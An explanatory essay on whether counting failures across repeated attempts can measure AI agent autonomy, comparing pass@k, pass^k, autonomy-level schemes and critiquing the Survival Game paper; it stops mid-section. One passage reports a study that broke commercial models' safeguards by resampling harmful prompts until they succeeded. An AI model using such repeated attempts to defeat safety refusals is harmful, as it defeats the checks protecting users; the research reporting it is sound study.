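# Can counting failures over repeated attempts measure AI autonomy?

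## Accuracy, repeated attempts and autonomy: the basic ideas

Developers usually test an AI system on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the results, and report the share of tasks it gets right. Many of the systems now being tested are agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as editing files or changing a flight booking. Some researchers run each task many times and count how often an agent fails before it succeeds, or check whether it succeeds on every run. A few also interpret the result as a level of autonomy, a sign that the system could work without supervision.

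Suppose two systems face the same ten tasks. System A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. System B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If each system tries every task once, both will score about 80%, so their owner can't tell from the scores which one could be left to work unsupervised.

That depends on things the score leaves out. An owner who knows which two tasks System A fails can give those to a person and leave the other eight to the system. No task can be safely left to System B in this way, because it may fail any of them on any day. But if something dependable checks each result and a failed attempt does no harm, System B will eventually complete all ten tasks by retrying, while System A will never complete the two it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that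 accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

### What each measure counts

Single-shot accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right when it tries each one once. The failure count, written X, is the number of failed attempts before the first success on a task. For System B the probability of exactly x failures and then a success is 0.2ˣ × 0.8, which gives a mean of 0.25 failures and a variance of about 0.31. For System A, X is zero on eight tasks and infinite on two, so its mean over the ten tasks is infinite as well. (The Survival Game, a 2025 benchmark from Tsinghua and Renmin Universities, reserves its top category, the Autonomous Level, for systems whose failure count has a finite mean and variance.)

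Counting successes or failures requires a verifier, which is whatever decides whether an attempt has succeeded. It can be a test, a person or the system itself. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) includes the verifier in its definition of a task, which consists of a description, a starting state, a set of tools, and a function that compares the final state with the starting state and returns 0 or 1. Benchmarks come with a verifier, but in ordinary work somebody has to supply one.

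Two further measures use the same repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. For example, if p is 0.8, three attempts all fail with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so pass@3 is 99.2%. All three succeed with probability 0.8³, so pass^3 is 51.2%. With ten attempts, pass@k rises to almost 100% and pass^k falls to about 11%.

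Pass@k suits work such as programming, where someone with good automatic tests can generate several solutions and keep one that passes. The benchmark *τ-bench* (2024), which simulates customer service, introduced pass^k because a customer whose refund goes wrong gains nothing from other runs in which it would have gone right. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) give the example of an agent with a 70% success rate, which has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) but only a 34.3% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). They call pass^k the true measure of production readiness for agents with no human in the loop.

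System A is a reason for doubting that last step.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shot accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Mean failure count | infinite | 0.25 |
| pass@3 | 80% | 99.2% |
| pass^3 | 80% | 51.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The bottom row shows a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, who compute (2p − 1)² from each task's success rate p and average the results over tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the system succeeds half the time. System A gets a perfect score even though it fails two tasks every time. It also scores higher than System B on pass^3, and its pass^k stays at 80% however large k grows. But if an operator drew three different tasks at random from a large pool with the same mix, either system would complete all three 51.2% of the time. The results differ because pass^k measures repeated success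 on the same task rather than success across different tasks.

The table's figures depend on applying the formula to each task first and then averaging the results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that putting the pooled mean pass rate into the formula generally gives a different quantity. For System A, it would give 51.2% instead of 80%, and the difference between the two systems would disappear again.

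### Estimating from a handful of runs

An evaluator can't observe p directly, so they run a task n times, count c successes, and use these to estimate the chance that k runs all succeed. The estimator in *τ-bench* divides the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to pick k runs from all n. With four successes in five runs and k = 3, that is 4 divided by 10, or 40%. El Filali and Bedar give a simpler formula, (c/n)ᵏ, which yields 51.2% from the same data.

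The simpler formula overestimates the system's reliability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* explains that it amounts to drawing from the observed runs with replacement, so the same run can be counted more than once as if it were a new one. If the true p is 0.8 and many evaluators each make five runs, the simpler formula gives about 58.5% on average, while the combinatorial formula gives the correct value of 51.2%.

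Both estimators also depend on how the runs affect one another. *ReliabilityBench* notes that pass^k equals the single-run success rate to the power k only if the runs are independent, and that runs often influence one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) requires that the order of the trials not matter, which holds when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Test environments try to ensure this by resetting everything between runs, but El Filali and Bedar mention leftover files and cached data, which can still make failures cluster or give the agent a head start. Outside a test, nobody resets anything, so an agent that cancelled the wrong booking on its first try faces a different, and probably worse, task on its second.

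### Failure within a single task

One can also measure when an attempt fails. The survival curve gives the probability that a system has worked through the first t units of a task, such as steps or hours, without failing. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit, given no failure so far. With a constant hazard of 20% per hour, the probability of survival is 80% after one hour, 64% after two and 51.2% after three. The calculation is the same as for pass^3, but with stages of one task instead of repeated attempts. If the hazard fell over time, a system that got through the early stages would be less likely to fail in each later one, whereas a rising hazard would make performance on long tasks worse than results on short tasks suggest.

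The time horizon summarises such a curve in one number. It is the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the hours in the example are hours of skilled human work, the 80% horizon is one hour and the 50% horizon is about 3.1 hours. The calculation treats any failure as final, so if a system notices and repairs its own mistakes, the definition of failure must account for those repairs.

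### What people mean by autonomy

These formulas include a person only as a possible verifier, whereas definitions of autonomy nearly always centre on the person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely, through driving automation, to present-day AI agents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored one of the more elaborate attempts to define autonomy for robots, drones and other unmanned systems. The terminology volume, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve the goals assigned to it. In the companion volume on metrics, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) describe that ability along three axes: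 the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and independence from humans. They explain the need for all three with the example of a washing machine, which nobody would call highly autonomous just because it runs a whole cycle without help.

Huang and colleagues propose measuring human independence by, for example, the time an operator spends intervening as a fraction of mission time, and the share of the plan that a human wrote in advance. In their reference table, intervention time approaches zero at the top and takes up 66% to 95% of the mission near the bottom. They list repeatability, the nearest thing in the framework to succeeding every time, among the things that make a mission complex, and want designers to write it into the mission's goals. On their scheme, a high pass^k would show that a system can meet a demanding specification, but not how much help it had.

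The best-known levels are those for cars, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The six levels, 0 to 5, describe how the human and the system divide the driving and the fallback when something goes wrong. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3 it does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also handles the fallback, within stated limits of place, speed or weather, and a Level 5 system does so without those limits.

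A higher level of driving automation does not necessarily mean a better machine. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather is technically much more demanding. According to SAE's standard, no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level as a statement of design intent, drawing on what it knows from development and testing, and a Level 5 feature that encounters a road it can't handle remains Level 5. Under the most widely known set of levels, then, a failure count cannot determine a system's level of autonomy.

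Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, apply the idea to software. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. They treat capability as separate from autonomy. An agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unattended in the background all day, while a far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before each action. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also separates the two.

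*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the need for human approval as a design choice, and reversibility as a property of the action itself. Reversibility affects failure counts because a system can only attempt the same task again if the first attempt had no lasting effects that matter.

### Ability and permission

Autonomy, in the plain sense, means operating without a human supervising, correcting or approving. A system may have the ability to operate this way, permission to do so, both, or neither. SAE International stopped using the word "autonomous" partly because researchers had long used it for systems with the "ability and authority" to make decisions independently, and looser usage had since blurred that meaning. A vehicle's SAE level can differ from what it is permitted to do. For example, a feature designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 when tested with a safety driver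 on board, and a car can be Level 5 even if the law bars it from crossing a border.

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate for permission and an "assisted evaluation" for ability. An outside body issues the certificate, which states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer has to renew it if any of these changes. In the assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts the tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success threshold on all of them, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise, a standby user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then more actively, until the agent reaches the threshold. The least help it needed determines its level.

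This procedure records human help, which failure counts leave out. However, it fits a little awkwardly with the authors' own definition, because a capable agent that can continue when the user doesn't answer would count as Level 5 even if its developers meant it to consult the user.

An opinion piece in eVTOL News, an aviation trade outlet, rejects grades of autonomy. It argues that an actor either performs a task autonomously or is supervised, and that autonomy exists only once the user has delegated the authority. If that is right, no test score could make a system autonomous, although a score might be a reason to grant it autonomy. This view is useful because it makes clear that somebody decides to grant autonomy and accepts the liability. However, it leaves no word for what the system can do before that decision.

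How good a system must be before someone lets it act depends on what safeguards are in place to catch its errors. A person who reviews each result before it takes effect catches many of them. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that people may tolerate unpredictable failures on one task in ten from an assistant, but not from a system that acts autonomously.

### Three claims about the same system

Results from repeated attempts can serve as support for any of three claims:

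- **The system finds an answer eventually.** The failure count and pass@k bear on this, provided that a verifier recognises the right answer and that failed attempts do no lasting harm.
- **The system succeeds every time.** This is what pass^k estimates, for the tasks and conditions of the test.
- **The system can be left unsupervised.** None of the repeated-attempt measures counts this. The closest candidates are the records of human help in ALFUS and in assisted evaluation, and even those don't include the cost of a mistake that nobody catches.

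System A succeeds on every attempt at eight of the ten tasks and never on the other two. System B will eventually solve all ten but is unlikely to solve any given one three times in a row. Whether to leave either system unsupervised is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named for. A failure count is a valid measure of autonomy only to the extent that several kinds of evidence, from the content of the tasks to what happens in real use, connect low counts with sound operation when no human is there to help.

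## The Survival Game and its Autonomous Level

The Survival Game comes closer to a claim about autonomy than other measures that use failure counts. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Intelligence Test* as a way to measure the intelligence of any person, animal or machine at any task. Their paper has also circulated as *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025), and they use the names "Intelligence Test" and "Survival Game" for much the same method.

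### From natural selection to three levels

The Survival Game starts with a story about evolution. The members of a species enter a room one at a time, and each faces the same critical question. Anyone who answers wrongly vanishes, and the species passes if at least one member answers correctly and survives. X is the number of individuals who fail before one finds the answer, so a species with N members passes when X is less than N.

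To turn this into a test for AI, Zhan and colleagues replace the queue with a single system making repeated attempts. They treat X as a random variable because a system may solve one arithmetic problem at once and need hundreds of attempts at another. They also drop N, preferring to judge the whole distribution of X without setting a limit, because researchers would disagree about how many attempts a system should get at a task such as classifying a photograph.

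The paper uses infinity in place of the limit. Its example is a monkey that types at random until it produces the works of Shakespeare. There are finitely many texts of that length, so the monkey would eventually succeed, but only after an impractically large number of attempts. The "Infinity Assumption" therefore treats a failure count as infinite once it approaches the number of possible answers. The paper compares this to treating the Sun as infinitely far away, so that its rays arrive parallel.

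The level then depends on whether the mean and variance of X are finite. Suppose that, for large x, the probability of exactly x failures falls as x⁻ᵅ, where α is the failure decay rate. The mean is the sum of each x times its probability. For large x, these terms scale as x¹⁻ᵅ, so the mean is finite only if α is greater than 2. The variance involves x² instead of x, so its terms scale as x²⁻ᵅ and it is finite only if α is greater than 3.

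| Level | Decay rate α | Mean of X | Variance of X | The authors' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | up to 2 | infinite | infinite | comparable to blind enumeration |
| Capable | above 2, up to 3 | finite | infinite | can solve the task, but unpredictably |
| Autonomous | above 3 | finite | finite | reliably finds the answer |

A run of 200 failures is a quarter as likely as a run of 100 when α is 2, and an eighth as likely when α is 3.

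### The argument for dropping supervision

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* argues that at the Capable Level, the number of failures varies so much from case to case that somebody still has to watch the system. At the Autonomous Level, the paper expects a system to find the answer after an acceptably small number of attempts, and concludes that such systems "may operate autonomously without relying on external supervision". One author's summary of the paper on Hugging Face says more bluntly that there is "no human oversight needed".

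They support this with an argument about learning. A system that finds correct answers by itself can train on them, which should reduce its failures further without anyone having to supply the answers. They argue that this is almost infeasible below the Autonomous Level, because finding each answer takes too many attempts or an unpredictable number of them.

This argument runs together two meanings of "supervision". In machine learning, the word refers to giving a system the correct answers to learn from. In a workplace, it means watching what somebody does and stepping in when necessary. A system that no longer needs an answer key may still need a person to stop it from deleting the wrong file. (It also needs a verifier to tell it which of its attempts succeeded.)

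The claim about learning also fits poorly with an example in the paper. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out solutions and receives a reward when it succeeds. Zhan and colleagues reason that the resources this takes depend on the number of failed attempts, and so are infinite at the Limited Level. Yet they acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, showed that reinforcement learning works in mathematics and coding, where they place the models they tested mostly at the Limited Level. They attribute this to the best models approaching the Capable Level in those subjects. Even if that's right, a system can evidently learn from its own attempts well before it reaches the Autonomous Level.

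### How the authors counted failures

Zhan and colleagues ranked all the possible answers by the model's scores, from highest to lowest, and treated this ranking as the order in which the model would try them. No system in the experiments retried anything. X is the reference answer's position in the ranking, minus one. An image classifier scores categories, a search engine scores documents, and a language model scores tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

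For language models, a person writes the reference answer. If it is longer than one word, the model receives the question and the first n words of the answer, and the researchers look up the rank the model gives word n + 1. They then add that word to the text, even if the model ranked another word higher, and repeat this for the next word. A long mathematical solution therefore produces a failure count for each word but none for the solution as a whole.

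Suppose that a person wrote "After the flood the family moved to Leeds", and that a model, having read everything up to "to", gives these probabilities to its top five words:

| Rank | Word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 30% |
| 2 | the | 20% |
| 3 | another | 10% |
| 4 | London | 6% |
| 5 | Leeds | 4% |

The Survival Game counts four failures here. If the model actually retried by drawing words at random with these probabilities until it produced "Leeds", it would fail 24 times on average. If the aim was only to continue the sentence sensibly, any of the five words would do, so the right count would be zero.

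A short theorem in the paper justifies the use of a reference answer. The human's answer is one of possibly many correct ones, so a system can't reach it in fewer attempts than it takes to reach the nearest correct answer. The count is therefore an upper bound on the true X. The paper presents this as a practical substitute for tasks such as proving theorems, where checking every attempt would take too many resources.

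Ranking makes the most sense for search engines, the field of Zhan's doctoral research, because someone reading down a page of results actually passes X other documents before reaching the one they want.

### Results

The simplest test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values, reached the Limited Level. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network that ignores the two-dimensional layout of the image, reached the Capable Level. A convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for local patterns such as strokes and edges, approached the Autonomous Level. Zhan and colleagues averaged each result over ten training runs. They take the ordering as a sign that the test works, since the model best suited to images did best. In their abstract they claim slightly more than this result shows, writing that AI systems achieve autonomy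 in simple tasks.

Everything harder came out at or near the Limited Level:

| Task | What the system ranks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | categories | Limited |
| Finding the image that fits a description | images | Limited, α about 1.7 or lower |
| Text search | documents | Limited, but close to Capable on an easy Wikipedia test |
| Recommendation | products, films, games, books, music, places | Limited, α below 1 |
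| Beginner-level coding | next word of the reference answer | mostly Limited, approaching Capable |
| School arithmetic | the final number | Limited, far from Capable |
| Competition mathematics | next word of a written solution | approaching Capable |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | the correct option | Limited, α below 1 |
| Short factual questions | words of the answer | Limited |
| Writing | next word of a human text | Limited |

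The language models had between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Limited computing resources ruled out larger models. Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 series by the Chinese company Alibaba. The writing tests covered Wikipedia, scientific and medical papers, patents, computer code, legal texts, and web pages in nine languages. Larger models generally had higher decay rates, but the gains shrank as the models grew.

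The same models that did fairly well on competition mathematics problems were far from the Capable Level on sums for schoolchildren. The authors see this as a significant difference between AI and human intelligence, but it could simply come from how they counted failures. On the school problems, the model had to give the final number without writing out any working. On the competition problems, it predicted each word of a human's solution from the words before it, and many of those words were easy to predict. A model could do well at this without being able to solve any of the problems itself.

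### Ranking as a stand-in for attempts

Several years earlier, *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that different ways of expressing the same idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a model's limited probability. The reference answer can therefore receive less probability than other correct strings. In the Survival Game, each correct wording that ranks above the human's choice adds one to the failure count.

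This doesn't always happen. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when the competition is harmless in multiple-choice tests. If all the unlisted wordings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options, they can't change which option the model picks. A correct answer that leads by this much also stays first in the Survival Game's ranking. Some of the game's tasks, such as sums and the text of the French and Chinese legal codes, have only one right wording, yet the models were at the Limited Level on those too. The objection is strongest for ordinary prose, where dozens of words may fit equally well, and the Survival Game paper's most dramatic forecast is based on those tasks.

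The paper's theorem doesn't justify its results for prose. If an upper bound on the failure count has a finite mean and variance, so does the true count, and a system that reaches the Autonomous Level by this method meets the paper's definition of that level. But the upper bound can be heavy-tailed even when the true count is always zero. The method can therefore show that a system is at the Autonomous Level, but it can't show that a system falls short, and nearly all of the paper's findings are that a system falls short.

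HumanEval, one of the paper's three coding benchmarks, has automatic tests for its problems, so a fairer measure of coding was available. Each model could have written whole programs until one passed, with the failures counted. That would have followed the paper's original definition of X much more closely than ranking the next word of a program someone else wrote.

It would also have made the models continue from their own choices. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes predicting the next token of a given text from generating a text, where each choice becomes part of what the model reads next. When generating a program, a model that makes a bad choice early has to work around it or fail. In the Survival Game, the human's word immediately replaces the bad choice. So the ranking underrates a model that prefers a different correct wording, and it also overrates one whose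 mistakes would have built up.

Comparing people with language models raises further doubts about the test. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web. They guessed correctly 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat all of them. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses did no better than the rest. Awkward word fragments may explain part of the gap, which narrowed considerably when the researchers looked only at whole words. First-guess accuracy also doesn't measure anyone's decay rate, although a separate experiment that used the probabilities people gave to candidate words still found them worse than small models. Zhan and colleagues accept that humans may fall short of the Autonomous Level at some tasks.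 But people routinely write letters and reports without supervision, so it would be strange if a test of whether a writer needs supervision ranked them below a small language model.

Part of the explanation may be that human writing is unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor, with the exact probability of each possible next word, could do no better than rank the words by those probabilities. The person would then choose the word at rank r as often as its probability implies, so the predictor's failure counts would fall off at the same rate as the probabilities.

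Two groups have measured how quickly language models' probabilities fall with rank. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, found exponents of about 1.4 to 1.7 across ten models with up to 3 billion parameters. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) reports about 1.8 for Llama 3.1 on Wikipedia articles. Neither paper discusses the Survival Game. Still, if these probabilities are roughly right, a model will have a decay rate below 2 on ordinary text and be in the Limited Level, simply because a person could have written many different things and the model's probabilities reflect that. If the true probabilities also fall this slowly, no model of any size could reach the Autonomous Level at writing. However, a better model might be justifiably more certain, and Narashiman and colleagues found somewhat steeper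 slopes in contexts where the models were less uncertain.

### Infinite averages from finite lists

An MNIST classifier chooses among ten digits, so at most nine can rank above the correct one. X therefore lies between 0 and 9, its mean can't exceed 9, and its variance can't exceed 20.25. By the literal definition, every digit classifier is at the Autonomous Level, including one that guesses at random. The same is true of every other task in the paper, since all the catalogues, document collections and vocabularies are finite.

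Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible answers is always finite, but they treat it as infinite because nobody would be willing to try them all. If X can be arbitrarily large, whether its mean and variance are finite depends only on how fast the tail of its distribution decays. The mathematics is correct, and the idealisation is reasonable for a search engine with millions of documents. It is much harder to defend for MNIST, where trying every answer takes ten attempts. Yet Zhan and colleagues use MNIST as their evidence that the levels separate good systems from bad ones, and it is the only task on which any system came near the top level.

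A decay rate α of 1 or less causes a different problem. The probabilities x⁻ᵅ then add up to infinity over an endless range, but probabilities must add up to 1. The recommendation systems and the models answering MMLU-Pro had decay rates below 1, so their failure counts can't follow such a power law indefinitely. The finite length of the list must be affecting the distribution in those cases.

The data also cover only a small part of the range. The decay rates for the language results come from fits to failure counts from 10 to 100, where a straight line on logarithmic axes fits almost perfectly for models of every size. Below 10 the distribution curves, and above 100 the points scatter. A good fit between 10 and 100 doesn't settle whether the mean is finite, because that depends on the distribution far beyond 100.

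Nor does the decay rate take any account of how often a system succeeds on the first attempt. Consider two more invented systems:

- **System C** is right first time in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, its failure counts have a decay rate of 1.8. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it fails about 0.2 times per task on average.
- **System D** always fails at least 20 times, after which its failure counts have a decay rate of 3.5. On average it fails more than 30 times per task.

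The Survival Game places System C at the Limited Level and System D at the Autonomous Level. Under its own definition, a smaller mean and variance indicate higher intelligence, but the levels depend only on whether those quantities are finite, and a finite number can be very large. Because the levels drop N, they don't show whether a species with ten members could expect to pass, which would require the actual failure counts.

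### The sandpile explanation

Zhan and colleagues also try to explain why failure counts follow a power law. They propose that human tasks have a property called criticality, which means a small change in the question can require a completely different answer. For example, a slight change in temperature can determine whether a material is superconducting, and a small difference in a suspect's behaviour can separate murder from manslaughter.

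They model this with the sandpile, a standard example from physics. Grains of sand fall on the points of a grid. When a point holds too many, it topples and passes sand to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. Most avalanches are small, but a few spread across the grid, and their sizes approximately follow a power law. The points represent concepts, an extra grain represents a small change to the question, and the size of the avalanche represents how much the answer changes.

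The paper then concludes that current AI systems rely on memorisation and exploration. It reasons that if a system has memorised the answer to a similar question and searches outwards from it, the number of attempts it needs will depend on how far away the new answer lies, so its failure counts will follow the same power law as the avalanches. A system that understood the task could work out the answer directly, with no failures. The paper adds that sandpiles on grids with more dimensions have larger exponents, and suggests that making a model bigger works in a similar way, by opening up new paths between concepts.

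The evidence for this is that two graphs have a similar shape. The authors simulated sandpiles in two, three and four dimensions, but they did not measure how far answers move when questions change, or observe a model searching outwards from a memorised answer. The experiments involved no search, since each ranking came from a single set of scores. It is also easy to get a nearly straight line on such a graph. When Narashiman and colleagues replaced a model's scores with random numbers from a bell curve, sorted them and plotted them against the logarithm of the rank, a straight line fitted about as well as it did for real models, although the slope was different.

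The perfect predictor described earlier is a counterexample to the inference about understanding. It gives every possible next word its correct probability, and it will still produce a power law if people's choices follow one.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) offers a different explanation for why some words are much harder to predict than others. Language combines small patterns into larger ones, so complex patterns vastly outnumber simple ones, but each appears less often. A model learns the rare patterns late in training, and a word stays difficult until the model has learned the patterns it depends on. Together, these two tendencies make difficulty approximately follow a power law. The theory concerns when a model learns to predict a word rather than where the word ranks, so it doesn't directly replace the sandpile, but it starts from facts about language that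 are easier to check than an analogy with sand.

### The forecasts

The paper's most quotable numbers are extrapolations. Zhan and colleagues plotted the decay rate against model size for the Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The points fell roughly on straight lines, which the researchers extended until the decay rate reached 3. To convert size into time, they assumed that the largest trainable model has one trillion parameters and that this limit doubles every 18 months, in line with Moore's Law.

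| Task | Parameters for the Autonomous Level | Time from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, law, coding | about 10¹⁸ | about 30 years |
| Factual questions, patents, medical and academic papers | about 10²¹ | about 40 years |
| General English web text | about 10²⁶ | about 70 years |

For 10²¹ parameters, the stated assumptions actually give about 45 years. The authors calculate that a model with 10²⁶ parameters would need 5 × 10¹⁵ Nvidia H100 chips just to hold it in memory. At $30,000 per chip, that would cost about 40 million times the market value of Apple. The summary on Hugging Face presents 10²⁶ as the size required for artificial general intelligence, but the authors measured how well models predict the next word of English web pages.

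The authors assume a straight line and call this assumption optimistic. The points stayed close to the line only for coding and factual questions. For the other tasks, the points curved downwards as the models grew, and the authors warn that a straight line could seriously overestimate the performance of larger models. They use it anyway because, they argue, better training methods might bring large models back up to the line.

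Even without the bend, the answer is extremely sensitive to the slope. Suppose, for illustration, that the 72-billion-parameter model has a decay rate of 1.5 on general text. To reach 3 at 10²⁶ parameters, the decay rate must rise by about 4.7% with every tenfold increase in size. If it rose by 4.2% instead, reaching 3 would take a model about 50 times larger, and if it rose by 5.2%, a model about 30 times smaller would be enough. The measurements cover little more than two tenfold increases in size, while the forecast extends over another fifteen.

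The forecast also assumes that models improve mainly by getting larger, even though the paper reports that more recent models tend to do better. It doesn't account for models that work through a problem before answering, run their own code, or check a proof and try again.

By late 2026, AI systems were proving new theorems and writing large working programs. None had anything close to 10¹⁸ parameters, which by the paper's arithmetic would fill the memory of 50 million H100s. This counts heavily against judging what a system can do by where a human's next word ranks in the model's scores. That rank was the basis for the paper's conclusions that models could "hardly perform basic addition and subtraction" and that solving human tasks with current AI technology was extremely difficult, if not impossible. The evidence does not strictly refute the forecast for mathematics and coding, because the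 forecast is about the rank itself, and a system can prove a theorem in its own way and still give a low rank to the words that a particular mathematician chose.

Rerunning the Survival Game on recent models, with real attempts and automatic checking, would be more informative than another extrapolation. Zhan's September 2025 publication list still showed the paper as a preprint and included no follow-up.

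## What the spread of failures shows that an average hides

The Survival Game's definition describes a system that retries, although its experiments used rankings. If a system does retry and each attempt is an independent draw, the distribution of its failure count depends only on its success probability p on each task and on how p varies across tasks.

### From one task to many

On a single task, the probability of x failures followed by a success is (1 − p)ˣ × p, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. This is the geometric distribution, with mean (1 − p)/p and variance (1 − p)/p², both of which are finite whenever p is above zero. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt at every task would therefore be at the Autonomous Level, even though it would fail 999,999 times on average before each success.

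On any one task, the probability of a run of failures falls exponentially with its length, so a power law has to come from differences between tasks. After k attempts at each task, the system has probably solved those whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, but not those whose p is well below it, so the share still unsolved is roughly proportional to the share of tasks with p below 1/k.

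Now suppose that the density of p, meaning how thickly tasks cluster around each value, is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. A small b means many nearly impossible tasks. The share of tasks with p below 1/k is then proportional to k⁻ᵇ, and so is the share with at least k failures. The probability of exactly x failures falls one power faster, as x⁻⁽ᵇ⁺¹⁾, which makes the Survival Game's decay rate α equal to b + 1. The mean is finite only if b exceeds 1, and the variance only if b exceeds 2. (The mean failure count is the average of 1/p, minus one, and that average is infinite when too many tasks have p close to zero.)

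The level therefore describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get closer to impossible for the system. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* acknowledges that its measure essentially ignores tasks a system gets right on the first attempt, and recommends the measure for error-sensitive work such as driving. This makes some sense, since the hard cases are often the ones that matter.

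### Three systems that change places

Systems C and D showed that the level can contradict single-shot accuracy. Three more invented systems bring in pass@k and pass^k:

| | System E | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability p | 5% on every task | spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 100% on 99% of tasks, 0 on the rest |
| Single-shot accuracy | 5% | 50% | 99% |
| Mean failure count | 19 | infinite | infinite |
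| Variance | 380 | infinite | infinite |
| Level | Autonomous | Limited | Limited |
| pass@10 | 40.1% | 90.9% | 99% |
| pass@100 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99% |
| pass^8 | 4 in 100 billion | 11.1% | 99% |

For System F, the density of p is flat, so averaging the geometric formula over all values of p gives P(X = x) = 1/((x + 1)(x + 2)). The share of tasks with at least k failures is 1/(k + 1). The flat density also means that b is 1 and α is 2, which puts the system at the very top of the Limited Level. Its pass^8 is the average of p⁸, or one ninth.

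System E is the only one at the Autonomous Level, and it is wrong 19 times out of 20. It narrowly comes first on pass@100, but it needs about 90 attempts per task to catch up with the others. The order is reversed on accuracy, pass@10 and pass^8. An owner who had to finish every task, and who had free retries and a perfect verifier, might choose System E, but it is hard to think of another reason to prefer it to System G.

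### Power laws in repeated sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let language models make many independent attempts at each problem. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts in four problem sets, GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), formal proofs and competitive programming, and 250 in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

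These models are now old, but later researchers have kept using the data because the results often followed a power law. Once a model had solved most of the problems, the share still unsolved fell roughly as k⁻ᵇ, where k is the number of attempts.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found it puzzling that the average failure rate can follow a power law as attempts increase, because the failure rate on any one problem should fall exponentially. They tested Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and tried to get past the safeguards of several commercial models with 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate on each problem and prompt did fall exponentially, even where the average followed a power law. They then proved, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p, the chance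 of success on a single attempt, behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. A suitable spread of difficulty is therefore enough to produce the power law.

Their fitted exponents for the Pythia models ranged from 0.194 for the smallest to 0.370 for the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. These correspond to an α of about 1.2 to 1.4, so the models are at the Limited Level even when the attempts are real. But the curve for the smallest model implies that about 74% of the problems remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, so most of the tail that decides the level lies beyond the data.

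In the safeguards experiment, the attackers' failure rate on one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, fell faster than any power law. Every prompt eventually worked within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts to slow the decline.

The same difficulty can arise when measuring b for better systems. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) estimated b at 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. They gave no estimate for two larger models, which solved almost all the problems within a few rounds and left too few unsolved to fit b.

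### The task set decides the level

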